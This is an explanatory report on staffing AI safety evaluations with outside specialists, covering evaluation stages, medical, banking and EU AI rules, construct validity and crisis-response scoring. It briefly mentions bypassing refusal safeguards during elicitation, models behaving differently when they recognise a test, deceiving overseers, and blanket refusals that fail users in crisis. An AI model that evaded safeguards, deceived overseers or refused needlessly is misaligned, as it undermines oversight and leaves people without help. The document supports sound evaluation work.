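# When an AI Safety Evaluation Needs Specialists from Outside Machine Learning

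## What a safety evaluation consists of and where outside specialists come in

An AI safety evaluation is a test whose result supports a claim about harm an AI system could cause or help cause. The claim may concern what the system can do (for example, break into a computer network), what it tends to do (deceive the people supervising it) or what it could help a person do (plan an attack). Developers run these tests before releasing a model. Governments also run them. The UK has had its own testing team since November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now work on shared methods through an international network.

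Machine learning researchers can build and interpret some of these tests alone, but others go wrong without a virologist, a psychiatrist, a statistician or a lawyer. In this report, an outside specialist is anyone whose expertise comes from a field other than machine learning, whether or not the developer employs them. Domain specialists, such as virologists, know the subject matter. Measurement specialists include statisticians, designers of clinical trials, and psychometricians, who build and check tests of human abilities and traits.

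There is no settled standard for staffing a safety evaluation. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) observed in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that the field had yet to agree on what a good evaluation is, let alone who should carry one out. The best way to decide who is needed is to look at the work stage by stage.

### The stages of an evaluation

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides the design of an evaluation into three steps: deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the results mean. Its example is a model that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. This section uses a version of that example and breaks the three steps into seven. Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and wants to claim that it gives a person without laboratory training no meaningful help in producing a dangerous virus.

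The first stage is to state the claim carefully, naming a kind of user and a kind of harm. This requires someone who knows how that user could cause that harm. The UK AI Security Institute called this work risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post published before it took its present name in February 2025, and noted that it often requires highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might follow them. A machine learning team knows which abilities have grown since the last model, which is why internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about what to test, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. But the team may not know where novices fail today. A chatbot that recites a textbook changes little if novices fail at the laboratory bench,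 but it may change a lot if they fail because they lack a workable plan.

Next the team defines the construct, or what it wants to measure, which here might be "help to a novice in the laboratory". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* document of July 2026, asks evaluators to write a precise operational definition, state what it leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. The sub-components of "help" could include accurate instructions, which a set of biology questions would test, and a shorter time to a finished plan, which requires watching people work. A score's construct validity is how well it reflects the construct. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that claims about an AI system's capabilities often do not match what the benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models)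 measures. Machine learning researchers are good at catching malformed questions and leaked answers, but they have had less practice at asking whether "help" is one thing or several, which psychometricians do routinely.

Evaluators next need to choose the tasks. They won't ask testers to grow a dangerous virus, so every task is a proxy, such as a harmless laboratory procedure or a written question about an experiment that has gone wrong. The AI Security Institute held that evaluators need to validate these proxies with domain experts and that prompts should fit the person in the risk model. If that person is inexperienced, the prompts should sound inexperienced, and evaluators can take them from recorded conversations with such users. Both points concern external validity, meaning how far a result holds outside the conditions of the test, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice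 requires model evaluations to demonstrate. Machine learning specialists can produce many tasks and keep them out of the model's training data, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether a question resembles the problems a beginner actually runs into. A statistician can use a power analysis to work out how many tasks the test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

Elicitation means drawing out the model's full ability, and machine learning researchers are the experts at this stage. The institute listed five methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, getting past the safeguards that make it refuse, and building a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A virologist who types questions into a plain chat window and gets refusals learns little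 about what the model could do for a determined user. This is called under-elicitation, because the setup makes the model look less capable than it is. A team that tunes its prompts on the same questions it later reports will instead get a score that is too high. The International Network therefore suggests three separate sets of items, with a rule of thumb of two to five items for first exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% held back for the final score.

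Ground truth is the set of answers or labels against which someone scores the model's output. For a multiple-choice question, it is the letter of the correct option. Open questions reveal more about a model but need a rubric, a written scheme that sets out what earns full or partial credit. The Network's definition of a rubric includes the words "developed with domain experts". For example, if a task is to explain why a novice's cell culture keeps dying, a machine learning researcher reading the chatbot's reply may be unable to tell a likely cause from an unlikely one, or either from nonsense that uses the right vocabulary. Looking it up will settle some cases, but not those that depend on knowledge gained from years of lab work.

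The grader is the person, program or AI model that does the scoring. Sometimes a simple program is enough. The AI Security Institute, for example, tests hacking skill by asking the model to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, and a program can check whether the model found it. For open-ended questions, the institute used AI models as graders, gave them rubrics written by domain experts, and calibrated them against human experts' scores. Machine learning researchers know how to build and tune such a grader, but they cannot produce the expert scores needed to check whether it works.

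Those expert scores can also be unreliable, since two virologists may mark the same answer differently. Inter-rater agreement measures how often different graders give the same item the same score, often with a correction for chance matches. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague or that experts in the field disagree, and telling which requires some knowledge of both virology and measurement. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes one way to combine subject and measurement expertise. Clinicians rate a model's answers using guidance that draws on psychometric practice, and the evaluators validate their AI graders against human ratings. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic likewise asks for clinical and subject-matter experts in both design and validation. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better in sophisticated domains,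 people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an output is.

The last step is to infer a claim from the score. Suppose the chatbot answers 70% of the troubleshooting questions correctly. Whether that helps a novice depends on what the novice could have managed with a search engine. The direct way to find out is an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the AI system. Such studies are easy to get wrong. CSET points to a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in the participants' own expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. A trial designer would consider that problem before recruiting anyone. Statisticians can help even with plain benchmark scores. NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences between individual test questions, to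 the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that in many cases these statistical models quantified the uncertainty of a score more precisely than current techniques do. The machine learning team is best placed to notice that a model found the answers online, or behaved differently because it recognised a test.

### Domain expertise, measurement expertise and independence

People who call for "outside experts" in AI testing may mean any of three things. One is domain expertise, such as a virologist's knowledge of why cell cultures die. Another is measurement expertise, which is needed to judge whether a score means what the evaluators think it means. The third is independence from the developer's control and money, which is not a form of knowledge, so an independent auditor may know no biology. In this report, an outside specialist is someone from outside machine learning,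 so a virologist on the developer's staff counts as one despite not being independent.

Ahmad and colleagues treat domain expertise and independent assessment as separate reasons to bring external testers into red teaming, the practice of having testers probe a model for harmful behaviour. Independent assessment, in their account, serves to reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, any more than a firm can audit its own accounts, and that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the domain expertise to design the criteria. The paper proposes its own method to fill that gap, which creates some incentive to overstate it. "Cannot credibly" also seems too strong as a general rule, because a conflict of interest is a reason to discount a result and ask to see the data,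 but it does not make a well-run test wrong. The observation about regulators is more useful for staffing, because it describes a body that is fully independent but knows too little about the subject.

Third-party testing does not currently bring in new disciplines reliably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that participation is voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that assessments deal mostly with what models can do and, increasingly, with what they tend to do. It cites the safety assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic made of each other's systems as a welcome recent development. In such an exchange, the testers are outside the developer's control, though they work for a competitor, and they may not bring any field of knowledge that the developer lacked.

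Expertise in a field such as virology does not include knowing how to write a test for a language model. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that domain experts often struggled with AI concepts and so had trouble understanding the task of helping to design evaluation criteria. The study identified two risks, which were weaker criteria and the use of experts' knowledge in an evaluation in ways they never fully approved.

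These differences affect what a developer should pay for. Hiring more staff virologists will not reassure readers who distrust a result because the company did the evaluation itself. If the problem is instead an error in the answer key, an independent auditor who assumes the key is correct will miss it.

### Where official guidance leaves the question open

Official documents recommend specialists freely. They are much less definite about when an evaluation cannot do without them.

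NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the institute's voluntary risk management framework, lists numbered outcomes for organisations to reach. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. It also calls for consulting domain experts, among others, "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Without that condition, Measure 4.1 calls for consulting domain experts and end users about the approach to measuring risk, and Measure 4.2 calls for experts' input on the results, to check that the system performs as intended. But NIST states that the actions are not a checklist, and it lets users pick the categories that suit their resources. Each organisation also sets its own risk tolerance, so it decides whether it needs a specialist, such as a virologist, whom it would have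 to pay.

The wording of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) may change, because NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That list does not include consultation with domain experts. Two other entries, Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2, seem more likely to change because they call for a range of disciplines alongside demographic diversity.

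NIST's newer drafts also leave much to the organisation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, notes that automated tests cannot meet every objective but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It gives a shortage of expertise as a reason to automate, though such a shortage could equally be a reason to hire. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, announced in August 2026, offers a four-stage method for building customised assessments, starting from the organisation's own objectives.

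The International Network's document covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out "expert capability assessment", which it says requires domain-specific expertise to judge whether an AI system performs specialised tasks at a professional level. It also leaves out uplift studies, red teaming, building new evaluations and interpreting results. These limits are sensible for a guide to automated testing, but they exclude most of the work in which specialists matter most. For the tests it does cover, the Network wants evaluators to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but it doesn't require the humans to be specialists.

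OpenAI's published practice comes closer to a rule. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a red teaming campaign starts by choosing testers to suit the goals of the test and the domains that have priority. For GPT-4, a language model, the company gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. Ahmad and colleagues write that the choice between human testers and an established benchmark depends on how mature the existing evaluations are and how much confidence they deserve. This helps a team choose which experts to invite, but they give no rule for deciding whether experts are needed in the first place, and write only that "some" risk assessments require domain knowledge. OpenAI's safety framework is looser still. The company's internal safety group "may opt" to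 get independent expert opinion on the evidence before it, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The AI Security Institute's early testing used tiers to decide when to involve experts. It ran automated tests first. A concerning or surprising result triggered closer manual work with some expert red teaming, and a large jump in capability could lead to full expert red teaming and uplift studies. This approach depends on the automated tests to detect problems, and the institute itself listed false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question.

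### Four proposed tests

The four tests below are an attempt at a more definite answer. They are proposed criteria and not an established standard. An evaluation needs outside specialists if any of these holds:

1. A law or regulator in the field where people will use the system already decides who must take part.
2. Another discipline, such as psychiatry or law, defines the thing the evaluators want to measure.
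3. Only a specialist can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
4. Nobody has yet shown that the method of measurement works for the claim it has to support.

Each of the four tests identifies a different way machine learning skill can fall short, and they do not all call for the same specialist. In the virus example, the third test calls for a virologist, who can say what is wrong with the dying cell culture. The fourth calls first for a trial designer or a psychometrician, because even excellent virologists could write and mark every question without establishing whether a high score means the model would help a novice. None of the tests covers independence, which a developer has to settle separately. The legal test comes first because, where it applies, the developer has no choice about whether to involve a specialist.

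## Does a law or regulator already decide who must take part?

To apply this test, the evaluation team identifies the system's intended use, looks up the rules for that use, and checks what they require of evaluators. Suppose a company sells one language model as a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors, as a component of a bank's lending system, and as a general chatbot. The rules on who must test the model differ greatly across these three uses.

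The intended use depends more on what the company claims than on what the model can do. Software that its maker sells for diagnosing disease is generally a medical device in both the US and the European Union. A general chatbot does not become one just because people describe their symptoms to it. The first things to check are therefore the advertising, the instructions and the contracts with customers.

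Mistakes are most likely at the last step, because a law may require testing but leave the company free to choose the testers. Rules that do cover the testers may require knowledge of the subject, independence from the developer, or a named person who is accountable for the result, but few require all three. The table summarizes six sets of rules and commitments as of December 2026.

| Rules | Binding? | Subject knowledge | Independence | Named person |
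|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Yes | Yes, though the maker picks the specialists | Mostly through the regulator's own review | A manager for the quality system |
| EU medical device rules | Yes | Yes, with detailed guidance | An outside body checks diagnostic software | Yes |
| US guidance on bank models | No | Yes, mainly in modelling | Yes, but reviewers can be bank staff | Yes, for each key activity |
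| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | For people who supervise the system in use, not for its testers | Only where an outside body must assess the system | No single post |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | Executives answer for risk management |
| White House Accord | No | No | Yes | A board committee |

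### Medical software

Medical device law comes closest to listing who must take part. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality rules for device makers on ISO 13485, an international standard. The standard requires design reviews to include specialists alongside the departments concerned, and anyone whose work affects product quality must be competent through education, training, skills and experience. It doesn't specify which specialists, so the maker of a diagnostic tool decides whether to include a cardiologist or a radiologist, and must be able to defend that choice to an inspector.

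FDA rules are more specific for clinical studies of devices that pose a significant risk to patients. The maker must choose investigators with the training and experience to study the device, and an ethics board must approve the study first. The rules require less independence inside the company. The FDA's older quality rules required each design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review, but the ISO clause has no equivalent wording. For products that need FDA review before sale, that review is now the main independent check.

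The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing assessment of the clinical evidence that a device is safe and works. European guidance from 2016, written for the previous law but still in use, describes who should carry it out. Evaluators need to know research methods (including study design and biostatistics), the device's technology, and how doctors diagnose and treat the condition. They should have a relevant degree and five years of documented experience, or ten years of experience if the task doesn't call for a degree, and they should declare their interests. The guidance therefore calls for both a domain specialist and a measurement specialist.

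The regulation requires makers to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance", who need not have a medical degree, since one in law or engineering can also qualify. For software that informs diagnosis, an outside organisation called a notified body must also check the maker's evidence. The European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation in December 2025, so a team that relies on these details should check the current text.

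### Bank models

SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter on the risks of relying on quantitative models, was the usual reference in US banking for fifteen years. It made "effective challenge" a standard term for critical review by people who can get a model changed. The three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, though many discussions of AI testing still cite the older letter.

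The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the concept of effective challenge and says that the people who provide it need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. Standing is easy to overlook when staffing an AI evaluation. A virologist who spots a bad question but cannot get it removed from the test is not providing effective challenge, despite having the expertise.

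The expertise in question is mostly in modelling. The section on validation, the check that a model performs as expected, refers to technical knowledge and modelling skill. The guidance mentions business managers and other users as people whose input can improve a model's development. For a conventional credit-scoring model, the expertise described fits a statistician better than an experienced loan officer. The reviewers can also be bank employees, because under the guidance the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the organisational structure. The guidance does recommend, as sound practice, naming the people responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring.

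The guidance sets no enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are novel and changing quickly. The guidance therefore does not cover the language model in the lending system, though it would cover an older statistical model doing the same job. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to use their own risk management to determine the controls on anything the guidance excludes. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones, so the exclusion may not last.

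### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and most of those duties have not started. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, education, law enforcement and judging whether someone is creditworthy. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

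Neither the diagnostic tool nor the lending system has to meet these duties yet. Even when they do, the Act will be of limited help with staffing, because it requires providers to test high-risk systems but doesn't list qualifications for the testers. Its clearest rule on competence requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most of the listed uses, including lending, the provider checks its own compliance. For medical devices, the outside bodies that already assess them do this.

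General-purpose models are on a different timetable, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not delay it. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious and widespread enough to affect the EU as a whole.

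The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet those duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts and confirms that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

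Appendix 3.4 of the Safety and Security chapter is the closest thing to a direct answer in any AI rulebook. As the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) words it, evaluation teams must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". Four risks are on every signatory's list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
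- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory that tests whether its chatbot would help with a dangerous virus therefore needs someone on the team who understands biological risk. This applies regardless of how much risk the developer thinks it can tolerate, whereas that judgment would matter under the voluntary NIST framework.

The appendix is looser about what counts as knowledge. It gives three indicative qualifications: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published evaluation method for that risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A machine learning researcher who built a widely used biology benchmark could meet the second without having worked in a laboratory. This flexibility is defensible because good evaluators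 come from many backgrounds, and a strict list of credentials would exclude some of them. But the same list covers both technical expertise and domain knowledge, so a developer could present a qualification in one as evidence of the other. The safer reading is that the team as a whole must have both.

The Code requires much of the work that measurement specialists do, but it does not name them. Evaluations must have internal validity, meaning that their results are accurate within the test itself. The Code's examples of how to show this include large enough samples, statistical power, control of confounding variables and reports of agreement between human annotators. Two virologists could therefore satisfy the wording on domain knowledge but still fail to meet the requirements for rigour.

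Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators as well as doing their own testing. These evaluators need "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and skill and experience in evaluating models. A university virologist who has never tested a language model would not qualify alone, nor would an AI testing firm with no biologist. An organisation can qualify, so the two kinds of expertise can come from different people. The Code defines evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and are free from its control in reaching their conclusions.

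A developer can go without external evaluators under two exceptions. The first applies if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if it searched early and found no one qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter in biology, where few candidates are likely to know both the science and how to test language models, and a developer could use that scarcity as an excuse. The Code provides some protection by requiring the developer to justify the absence of external evaluators in its report to the EU's AI Office. The internal team still needs domain knowledge under either exception.

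The Code makes senior executives responsible for systemic risk. A company can meet this requirement by making one executive responsible for managing the risks and another, such as a chief risk officer with no role in research or product development, responsible for monitoring that work. Smaller companies can do less. These people answer for the company's risk management as a whole, and no clause requires a named virologist to sign off on the finding that the chatbot gives novices no meaningful help.

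### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies committed to four layers of control: internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it.

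The Accord commits companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This commitment does not specify what the auditor must know. The Accord does mention biosecurity and chemical threats, but as areas for the company's internal controls to cover.

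An auditor could therefore do everything the Accord describes without consulting a biologist. If a company runs a biology test with a faulty answer key on schedule and acts on the scores, its controls are operating as intended. A good auditor might well ask whether the controls themselves were sound, but that would be the auditor's choice, because the Accord sets no detailed standards for what auditors must test, as National Law Review points out.

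The companies have since agreed to deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that each company would hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. This description of the auditor's job is broader than the Accord's, but it still doesn't mention subject knowledge. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

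NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists specialised domain knowledge among the things that third-party evaluators bring. Some do, but recent appointments suggest that companies look first for AI expertise. In November 2026 OpenAI announced four independent assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which are AI research groups. Such groups are a sensible choice for testing whether a model deceives its overseers, which is a question about AI, but less so for judging advice on growing a virus, unless they bring in biologists.

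Public criticism has focused on independence instead. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual researchers and choose which staff they speak to. Anthropic's first "embedded evaluator", a team that works inside the company, comes from Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

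### False alarms and misses

Looking up the rules can wrongly suggest that an evaluation needs a specialist, usually because someone checked the rules for the company instead of the use. Banks are heavily regulated, but a tool that turns a bank's meeting recordings into minutes doesn't need a credit-risk expert to test it. Regulators make some of these distinctions themselves. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank may do little more for an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material. The AI Act likewise exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, even in a sensitive area such as recruitment.

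A rule can also apply in full but bring in the wrong specialist for the safety claim being evaluated. The cardiologist brought in under device law can judge whether the diagnostic tool's suggestions are sound. But if the claim is that an attacker cannot extract patients' records from the tool, the cardiologist can add little and the team needs a security tester.

Misses are more serious. In the virus example, no regulator has written rules for evaluating products that help people make biological weapons, because nobody sells a product for that use. A team that looks only for rules about its general chatbot's intended use will find none and may conclude that it doesn't need a virologist. The Code of Practice avoids this mistake by starting from the risk. Teams should likewise look for rules about the harm in question as well as the intended use.

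The Code covers only developers of the most advanced models, and only those that sign. A university group or a small company testing a model for biological risk is outside it but needs a biologist just as much. The Code's list of four risks also leaves out others that may need specialists, such as a chatbot making vulnerable users' delusions worse. The Code mentions public mental health as something for developers to consider when they look for further risks, but it does not require them to have domain knowledge, such as a psychiatrist's, until they have identified a systemic risk of that kind.

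General-purpose models have no single field of use, so the rules to look up are those for the field that the developer's safety claim is about. People ask the same chatbot about medicines, mortgages, divorce and homework. Looking up the rules for every field would bring in nearly every profession, and looking up none would free the developer from any requirement. If a developer claims that its chatbot does not give dangerous advice about medicine doses, the relevant rules are medical ones. They probably don't bind the developer, since it doesn't sell the chatbot as a medical device, but they are still a good guide to who should take part in the evaluation. European regulators already expect people who assess clinical evidence to understand both the condition and the design of studies, and a chatbot's advice on doses is no easier to assess.

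Even when a law or regulator requires certain people to take part, the evaluation may need others as well. When there is no such requirement, the developer is free to choose, but the team still has to ask whether it understands what it is trying to measure.

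## Is the thing being measured defined by another field?

Many safety claims depend on words that another field has already defined. Psychiatrists have criteria for psychosis, courts have long had to decide when one person has unduly influenced another, and virologists can say what makes a virus more transmissible. When a claim depends on such a word, someone from that field has to help define it before anyone writes test questions. This is true even when experts disagree. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers distinguish persuasion from manipulation in different ways, and a machine learning team that doesn't know this will take a side without realizing it when it picks a definition.

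A measure's name doesn't reliably show whether another field defines it. "Hallucination" comes from psychiatry, but in AI research it means a false statement that a model presents as fact, and psychiatric expertise doesn't help in counting invented citations. "Refusal rate" sounds technical, but using it to evaluate conversations about suicide involves an unstated clinical judgement. A better test is whether a practitioner in the other field could explain why a model with a perfect score is still unsafe.

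### From a word to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists have worked on for over fifty years in measuring concepts such as ideology and democracy. It adapts a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The four levels are the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. For example, suppose a developer wants to claim that its chatbot rarely manipulates people who ask it for advice about money.

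The background concept is everything people mean by "manipulation", and no single test can cover all of those meanings. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, and others as trickery or pressure. Much of the research on the psychology of persuasion measures how far people's attitudes change, regardless of what changed them. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

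The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an observer could see. The team might decide that the chatbot manipulates a user when it tries to change a decision by hiding or misstating something relevant, or by playing on fear, guilt or loneliness. The team then lists indicators, the variables it will record, such as invented deadlines, false claims of authority and appeals to guilt. It also has to decide how to combine them. Simply adding them up treats one appeal to guilt as equal to one invented deadline, and a psychologist may know of reasons to weight them differently. Because this definition counts tactics, it includes attempts that fail and leaves out a chatbot that changes someone's mind with accurate arguments. A definition based on changed decisions would exclude the failed attempts and include the accurate arguments, and testing it would require human participants.

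Measurement instruments are the procedures that turn the definition into numbers, including annotation guidelines, prompts for an AI grader and scoring rules. Wallach and colleagues compare three choices of annotator for their running example, text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists are good at identifying linguistic patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are probably cheapest but may need more training. For manipulation, the equivalents might be psychologists, people who have lost money to fraud, and crowdworkers.

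The measurements are the resulting numbers, such as 12 of 400 conversations (3%) containing at least one of the listed tactics. The meaning of that 3% depends on where the conversations came from. A random sample of real requests for financial advice would support a claim about the people who made them, but the same rate on prompts that engineers wrote to provoke the model would be weak evidence about ordinary users.

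Before anyone relies on the number, the team has to check it, a process that Wallach and colleagues call interrogation. They describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, and several would be useful here:

- Content validity is about what the definition leaves out. In the example of demeaning text, a member of the affected group might point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".
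- Discriminant validity requires the score to differ from scores for other things. If the manipulation score rises only when the chatbot is rude, it will miss a polite manipulator.
- Predictive validity concerns events outside the test. Users in high-scoring conversations should more often regret what they did with their money.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. A developer that trains its model to avoid urgent language might also suppress a justified warning to someone about to pay a scammer.

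Wallach and colleagues think conversations with social scientists and other experts help most during systematisation and interrogation, so a psychologist on the evaluation staff need not write the software. The definition should also be a separate document in plain language, so that a psychologist who may not be able to follow a grader's code can still object to the definition.

Machine learning researchers often skip this document and go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

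The same gap appears with constructs that look easy to count. A program can find every passage a model has copied word for word from its training data, but someone first has to decide how long a passage must be to qualify. Wallach and colleagues ask whether the minimum should be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50. If the claim is about copyright, setting that minimum requires a lawyer.

The rule proposed here is stricter than theirs. They tell readers that a team can use the framework without consulting anyone, although consulting someone is "probably a good idea" for high-stakes uses. That seems too lenient for safety claims, because a team with no psychologist can fill in all four levels and still have no way of knowing which tactics are missing from its list.

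### How often benchmarks lack an agreed definition

The best evidence on current benchmarking practice comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 reviewers, matched to papers by expertise, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, a reviewer filled in a standard form about what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into simpler categories, which the first reviewer checked.

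Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the thing they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that many definitions were possible or none was clear. These figures imply that about 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or noise. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity (53.4%).

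A contested definition is not always a fault, because researchers with different purposes can reasonably choose different definitions, provided that they state them. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that a software engineer may want to measure "mathematical ability" to learn how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thinking.

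The figures warrant caution, partly because the reviewers agreed only moderately. Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly selected papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the reviewers were experts in machine learning or language processing, yet they had to judge whether definitions from other fields were in dispute. They counted a benchmark based on established psychometric categories as having widely agreed definitions. Psychologists may well agree on what those categories mean for people, but it is much less settled whether they mean anything for a language model.

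The papers also date from 2024 or earlier, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. The review is therefore better evidence of a habit among the researchers who build many safety tests than of a failure rate for today's safety evaluations. Still, the definitions used in alignment benchmarks were often contested (the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example), so there is little reason to expect safety work to do better.

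### When a refusal is the unsafe answer

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) treats a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing for a given input. This definition is narrower than the one in this report because it excludes tests of specific capabilities. When a user mentions suicide, the right response is a clinical question, and a common machine learning metric can score a worse response higher.

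Two models might each receive 100 messages from people who say they are thinking of harming themselves. One declines to discuss the subject every time. The other withholds information about methods but asks whether the person is safe, responds to what they have said and helps them reach a crisis line. If the metric is the share of messages refused, the first model scores 100% and the second may score close to zero, although most clinicians would rank the second higher. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the guidance: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

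Part of the remedy is to score both harmful compliance and needless refusal as failures, which a machine learning team can set up alone. The rest of the rubric requires clinical judgment about when the model should urge a call to the emergency services and which expressions of sympathy might reinforce a dangerous belief. For example, clinicians often ask people directly about suicidal thoughts, but an untrained grader could easily mark such a question as harmful. Anthropic also notes in its wellbeing guidance that slang, coded terms and crisis services differ between regions, so the details of the rubric vary by place.

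Handling a crisis well also requires more than one skill. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to sources of help. A refusal rate measures neither skill. A single "crisis score" that averaged the two could make a model look acceptable even if it spotted distress every time but never referred anyone to help.

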